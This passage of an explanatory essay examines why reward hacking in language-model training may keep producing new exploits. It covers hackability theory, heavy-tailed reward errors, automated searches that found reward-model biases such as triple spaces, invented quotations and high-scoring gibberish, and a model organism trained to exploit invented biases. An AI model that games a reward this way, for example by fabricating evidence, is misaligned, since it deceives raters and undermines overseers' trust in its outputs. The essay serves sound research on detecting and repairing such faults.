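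A more capable model can also do things that were impossible when the team searched. A chatbot without tools cannot fail to mention a missing file when it reports on a task, so searching its outputs could never reveal that exploit. Good-Turing and Chao1 estimate what a search has missed only among the kinds of exploit it could have found. They need new findings from each new model, collected after optimisation, and each estimate applies only to that model and search method.

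## Evidence that new exploits can keep being found

The argument that exploits will never run out rests partly on theoretical work showing that almost any imperfect reward can mislead a policy somewhere. Recent searches have also found exploits that no one had listed before.

### Why almost any imperfect reward can mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards *hackable* if some change of policy raises the average of one and lowers the average of the other. When policies can choose at random, with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or if one of them gives every policy the same score.

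Ranking every policy correctly is much harder than ranking every answer correctly. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers:

| Answer | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 0 |
| Fair | 6 | 4 |
| Good | 10 | 10 |

The reward ranks the answers correctly. A policy that always gives the fair answer averages 6 on quality and 4 on reward. A policy that gives the good answer half the time and the poor one half the time averages 5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the reward and lowers the quality. To rule out every such case, the reward would have to equal true quality, apart from a positive scale factor and a constant for each prompt. No reward model fitted to human choices will match quality that closely, however many biases the developer corrects.

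The result has exceptions when the developer considers only some policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite list of policies that behave differently, some imperfect but informative reward cannot mislead. Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom is safe, but rewarding it for the attic alone is not, because it then earns more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both other rooms. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to two policies, the reference policy and the best policy for a repaired reward, and proves under its assumptions that the repaired reward cannot mislead between them. That is close to what a developer wants to know, but the next round of training produces a different policy, which the proof does not cover.

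RLHF with a KL penalty still meets the theorem's conditions. The policies within a given distance of the reference model include every small adjustment to its probabilities, and the theorem covers any set of policies that allows all such adjustments.

This conclusion shows that a harmful change of policy exists, but not that training would make that change. Skalse and colleagues themselves write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". In the three-answer example, ideal training never lowers average quality. As β falls, average quality changes in proportion to the covariance between reward and quality, which cannot be negative when both rank the answers in the same order. If the three answers start out equally common, average quality rises from 5.3 to 6.9 at β = 10 and approaches 10 as β approaches zero.

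The theorem also sets no minimum for the harm. If each correction halved the largest loss of quality that a reward could cause, the reward would stay hackable forever, but the possible harm would approach zero. So although the theorem makes a perfect reward look unattainable, exploits could still soon become too small to matter.

### Rare answers with extreme scores

The KL penalty is supposed to limit how far a policy can move towards an exploit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the penalty can fail when the errors in a reward are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly with their size than any exponential curve.

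Suppose the chance that an answer's score exceeds t because of an error is 1/t². One answer in a million then scores above 1,000. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time gains at least 10 points of average reward, at a KL divergence of only 0.08. It could get the same gain by giving answers that score above a million just once in 100,000 attempts, at a divergence of 0.00015. In both cases the reward is much higher, even though the policy has barely changed and its other answers are no better. If errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.08 could raise the average error by at most 0.4 points.

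With lighter-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues found that weakening the penalty raises quality without limit, provided that true quality has no upper limit and the errors are independent of it. But errors in real reward models are probably not independent of quality. An invented quotation, for instance, can raise the score and make the answer worse. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this dependence explains why quality fell under strong optimisation in earlier experiments, even though the reward models in their own tests appear to have light tails.

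Two tests examined the tails of the reward distribution. In the first, the scores that one reward model, Starling 7B, gave to 16,000 texts written by a Llama model roughly followed a bell curve. In the second, an automated search looked for token strings with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and added only about 0.02 to the average reward. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, so it cannot rule out rarer ones with more extreme scores.

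Some training methods also limit the effect of extreme scores. GRPO rescales the scores in each group, so one extreme answer in a group of eight can be at most about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, however high its raw score. Heavy tails therefore look like a minor problem for current rating-based training. Training can reinforce flattery and padding even without heavy tails, because both already appear in ordinary answers and earn modest rewards.

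### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued that forbidding one bad solution often leads an optimiser to the most similar solution that is still allowed. In the standard example of this *nearest unblocked strategy*, programmers tell an AI to make people happy, discover that it plans to give them heroin, and penalise this. The AI turns to cocaine, then to a drug that is not on the list of banned drugs, and then to paying other people to administer heroin.

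The argument depends on three assumptions: the system searches for whatever best meets its criterion, it has more options than anyone can list, and the criterion leaves out some of what people value. Training on ratings roughly satisfies all three, although the search is limited by what the policy already tends to write.

A narrow correction can make an exploit return in a new form, even in the ideal policy. Suppose the reference model uses bullet points, numbered lists and prose equally often, and the reward gives both kinds of list an extra point. At β = 0.2, the policy uses each kind of list 49.8% of the time. If the developer removes the extra point for bullets only, the policy uses numbered lists 98.7% of the time. Removing it for all lists returns each layout to one third.

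Whether an exploit returns in a new form therefore depends heavily on how broadly the developer defines the fault. The new form must also be a substitute for the old one. Headings don't qualify as a substitute for bullet points because the two usually appear together. A reward model that learns from examples may also apply a correction more widely than a hand-written ban would. For example, it may stop rewarding numbered lists after seeing only examples of needless bullet points.

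The argument leaves open whether the substitutes eventually run out. If only five layouts earn undeserved reward, five narrow corrections are enough. In the happiness story, new problems keep appearing because the AI becomes more capable and so gains new options. The argument is therefore a better guide to what happens between generations of models than to what happens when the same model is corrected repeatedly.

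### An automated search finds triple spaces

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) searched for exploits in Skywork V2 8B without starting from a list. The model ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time and is also the reward model in the length-penalty experiment.

A language model read several answers to the same prompt, along with their scores, and suggested features that the high-scoring ones shared. Other models rewrote answers to add or remove each feature while changing as little else as possible. The researchers kept features that raised the reward model's score but made answers worse according to an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. A language model then proposed variations on the most promising features, and the cycle repeated.

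The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidate exploits from seven of them. On new prompts, 10 of the 17 passed strict statistical tests showing both that the reward model scored them higher and that the judge rated them worse. They included putting three spaces between words and adding an uncited quotation from a named official.

The triple spaces came from a chance observation. One sampled answer contained a typing error, so the language model suggested that errors might raise the reward model's score. Errors lowered the score, and repeated words lowered it more. Another variation, extra space between words, raised the score by 0.91 points, and triple spaces raised it by 0.41.

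This is good evidence that published lists of exploits are incomplete, even for a leading reward model. Wang and colleagues think they probably missed no obvious, widespread bias but have not exhausted the search. In tests with biases they had planted, the first step worked best when a fair share of the sampled answers had the feature and a fair share lacked it. It could not suggest a feature that none of the answers had. Some biases also exist only for certain requests. The reward model strongly preferred lists in how-to guides but not across a broad mix of prompts, so a search of other topics could well find more.

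Whether such a bias would matter in training depends on how often the policy already shows it. If a share p of the reference model's answers have a feature, and the feature adds Δ points to answers that are otherwise equal, the ideal policy uses it more than half the time when

Δ > β · ln((1 − p) / p)

Lamparth and colleagues used β = 0.02 with this reward model. If one answer in a million had triple spaces throughout, the threshold would be 0.28 points, so a lead of 0.41 would be enough for the ideal policy to adopt them. Real training would probably never lead a policy to adopt them, because it can reinforce only answers that the policy writes. A run that sampled 300,000 answers would have about a 26% chance of including at least one such answer. These figures are rough, since GRPO also rescales the scores. Wang and colleagues also note that a policy may not learn some of the biases they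 describe because the text is so unlike what it normally writes.

Invented evidence is more worrying because language models already produce it. When Wang and colleagues added plausible false details to answers about events that never happened, the score rose by an average of 2.52 points, but the judge preferred the altered answer only 16% of the time. If 1% of the reference model's answers to such questions contained false details, they would appear often during training, and the threshold would be 0.09 points.

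Triple spaces do little harm, and anyone reading the output would notice them and could reject them, but a rater would have to look for the source of a quotation to discover that it was false. Wang and colleagues did not collect human ratings, so their results do not show which of the ten features would fool people. They also describe the quotation as a possible special case of a broader preference for fabricated detail, which would make it a new form of a familiar fault. The number of kinds of exploit that remain depends on how exploits are grouped, as the estimates of undiscovered kinds showed.

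### High scores for meaningless text

In April 2026, Zhang, Huo and colleagues found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that leading reward models, including the top-ranked Skywork model, could score meaningless text above reference answers written by GPT-5. Random text scored very low, so the high scores were not simply a reaction to unfamiliar input, and it took a deliberate search to find the meaningless text that scored well.

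This finding suggests that a reward model has many errors, not just a few. The number of possible strings is enormous, and human comparisons cover almost none of them. If a developer adds some of the strings already found to the training data as bad examples, a new search may still find others.

This is much weaker as evidence about assistants. Zhang and colleagues trained the attacking model to find such text, and they turned off the KL penalty. The best string in Kwa and colleagues' search had a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰ under the language model. With a KL penalty of β = 0.02, an equally improbable string would need a reward lead of about 27 points before the ideal policy preferred it. A model in ordinary training would also have to write the string by chance before it could be rewarded for it. People recognise the text as gibberish, so human reviewers would reject it, and it is not a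 rater exploit unless it also raises people's ratings.

The result matters more for developers who train for a long time with little or no KL penalty and few human checks. Even these developers would notice nonsense sooner than a subtle falsehood.

### Exploits that training never rewarded

Training can strengthen an exploit by rewarding it directly. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can also generalise from some rewarded exploits to others that were not rewarded.

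Researchers invented 52 biases that reward models might have, including a preference for recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate does not belong, and a preference for an unconventional way of naming variables in Python code. They continued training Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented articles, memos and chat logs that described these biases as real. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases, first with examples and then with reinforcement learning, and left the other five out of this stage.

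The model also began to exploit the five held-out biases more often, and it picked up new ones from its prompt. In one test, the prompt included several news articles, one of which reported that reward models give higher scores to answers with code blocks. When the researchers asked about a different article, on solar panels, the model put part of its answer in an unnecessary code block. Anthropic, where most of the researchers worked, points out that the only link between the 52 behaviours is the model's knowledge that reward models supposedly score them highly.

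If an ordinary assistant acquired this tendency, correcting exploits one at a time would work poorly. After the reward for chocolate was removed, the model would still look for other behaviors that it predicted would score well, and every published paper about a new bias could supply another exploit. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, have since released a public version of the model organism for further tests.

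However, nobody has shown that ordinary training produces such a model. Marks and colleagues used invented documents to teach the model about 52 biases, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. Before that second stage, the model exploited the biases about as often as the original Claude did, so knowledge alone had very little effect. The biases were also fictional, so a real reward model would not have rewarded most of them, and further training on real ratings should have discouraged them.

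Real conditions differ from the experiment in ways that could make the tendency weaker or stronger. Current models have read many papers about length bias and flattery, which are real biases. But developers usually try to remove such biases rather than deliberately reward dozens of them at once. The experiment shows how models could keep finding new exploits, but not how likely that is.

### Stronger models and better graders

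More capable optimisers have found behaviours that weaker ones missed. Skalse and colleagues cite work in which a simulated running animal, trained with better optimisation, learned to cartwheel and scored so far above earlier programs that it broke the simulator. They also cite Pan and colleagues, who ran nine tests with deliberately imperfect rewards and found reward hacking in five. Both examples involve control tasks rather than written answers. For assistants, the clearest source of new exploits is new kinds of work, such as tasks that require tools.

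Graders have improved too, but a high benchmark score has not guaranteed a reliable grader. The Skywork model that rewarded triple spaces and gibberish led its benchmark at the time. Fein and colleagues still found familiar biases in the strong reward models they tested. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison in which PPO training with the reward model that scored highest on RewardBench produced the weakest policy.

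A new grader can also have new faults. Some developers now have an AI judge score answers against a written rubric. Wang, Hao and colleagues warn in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that policies may exploit the judge's biases, often subtly and several at a time, which makes the exploits hard to separate and correct.

Repairs do help, however, and some no longer need a list of known faults. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to explain why a reward model scores one answer above another. They tested each explanation by adding the feature it described to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. They then added features that seemed unrelated to quality to rejected answers and retrained the reward model on these edited answers. The retrained model was more robust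 on reward-hacking tests and largely kept its general accuracy.

Even after special training, fewer than half of the explainer's suggestions passed the test in both directions, so many of the exploits a language model suggests may not be real. The gains are also consistent with those from Liu and colleagues' edits and from Pathmanathan and Huang's search for a reward model's own mistakes. All of these methods made known or discovered faults less rewarding. In earlier experiments with repeated rounds of repair, over-optimisation also tended to shrink.

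More capable language models should help both sides. They can produce a wider range of answers during training, and Wang and colleagues expect better models alone to improve their own search. The threshold formula suggests that graders may have an advantage for exploits that are already possible. If a stronger model makes an exploit more common, from one answer in a million to one in a thousand, the lead the exploit needs to take over falls by only half. A grader that halves the exploit's undeserved lead cancels the change. It can do this without finding every exploit, but it must reduce the reward for exploits its developer has never seen.
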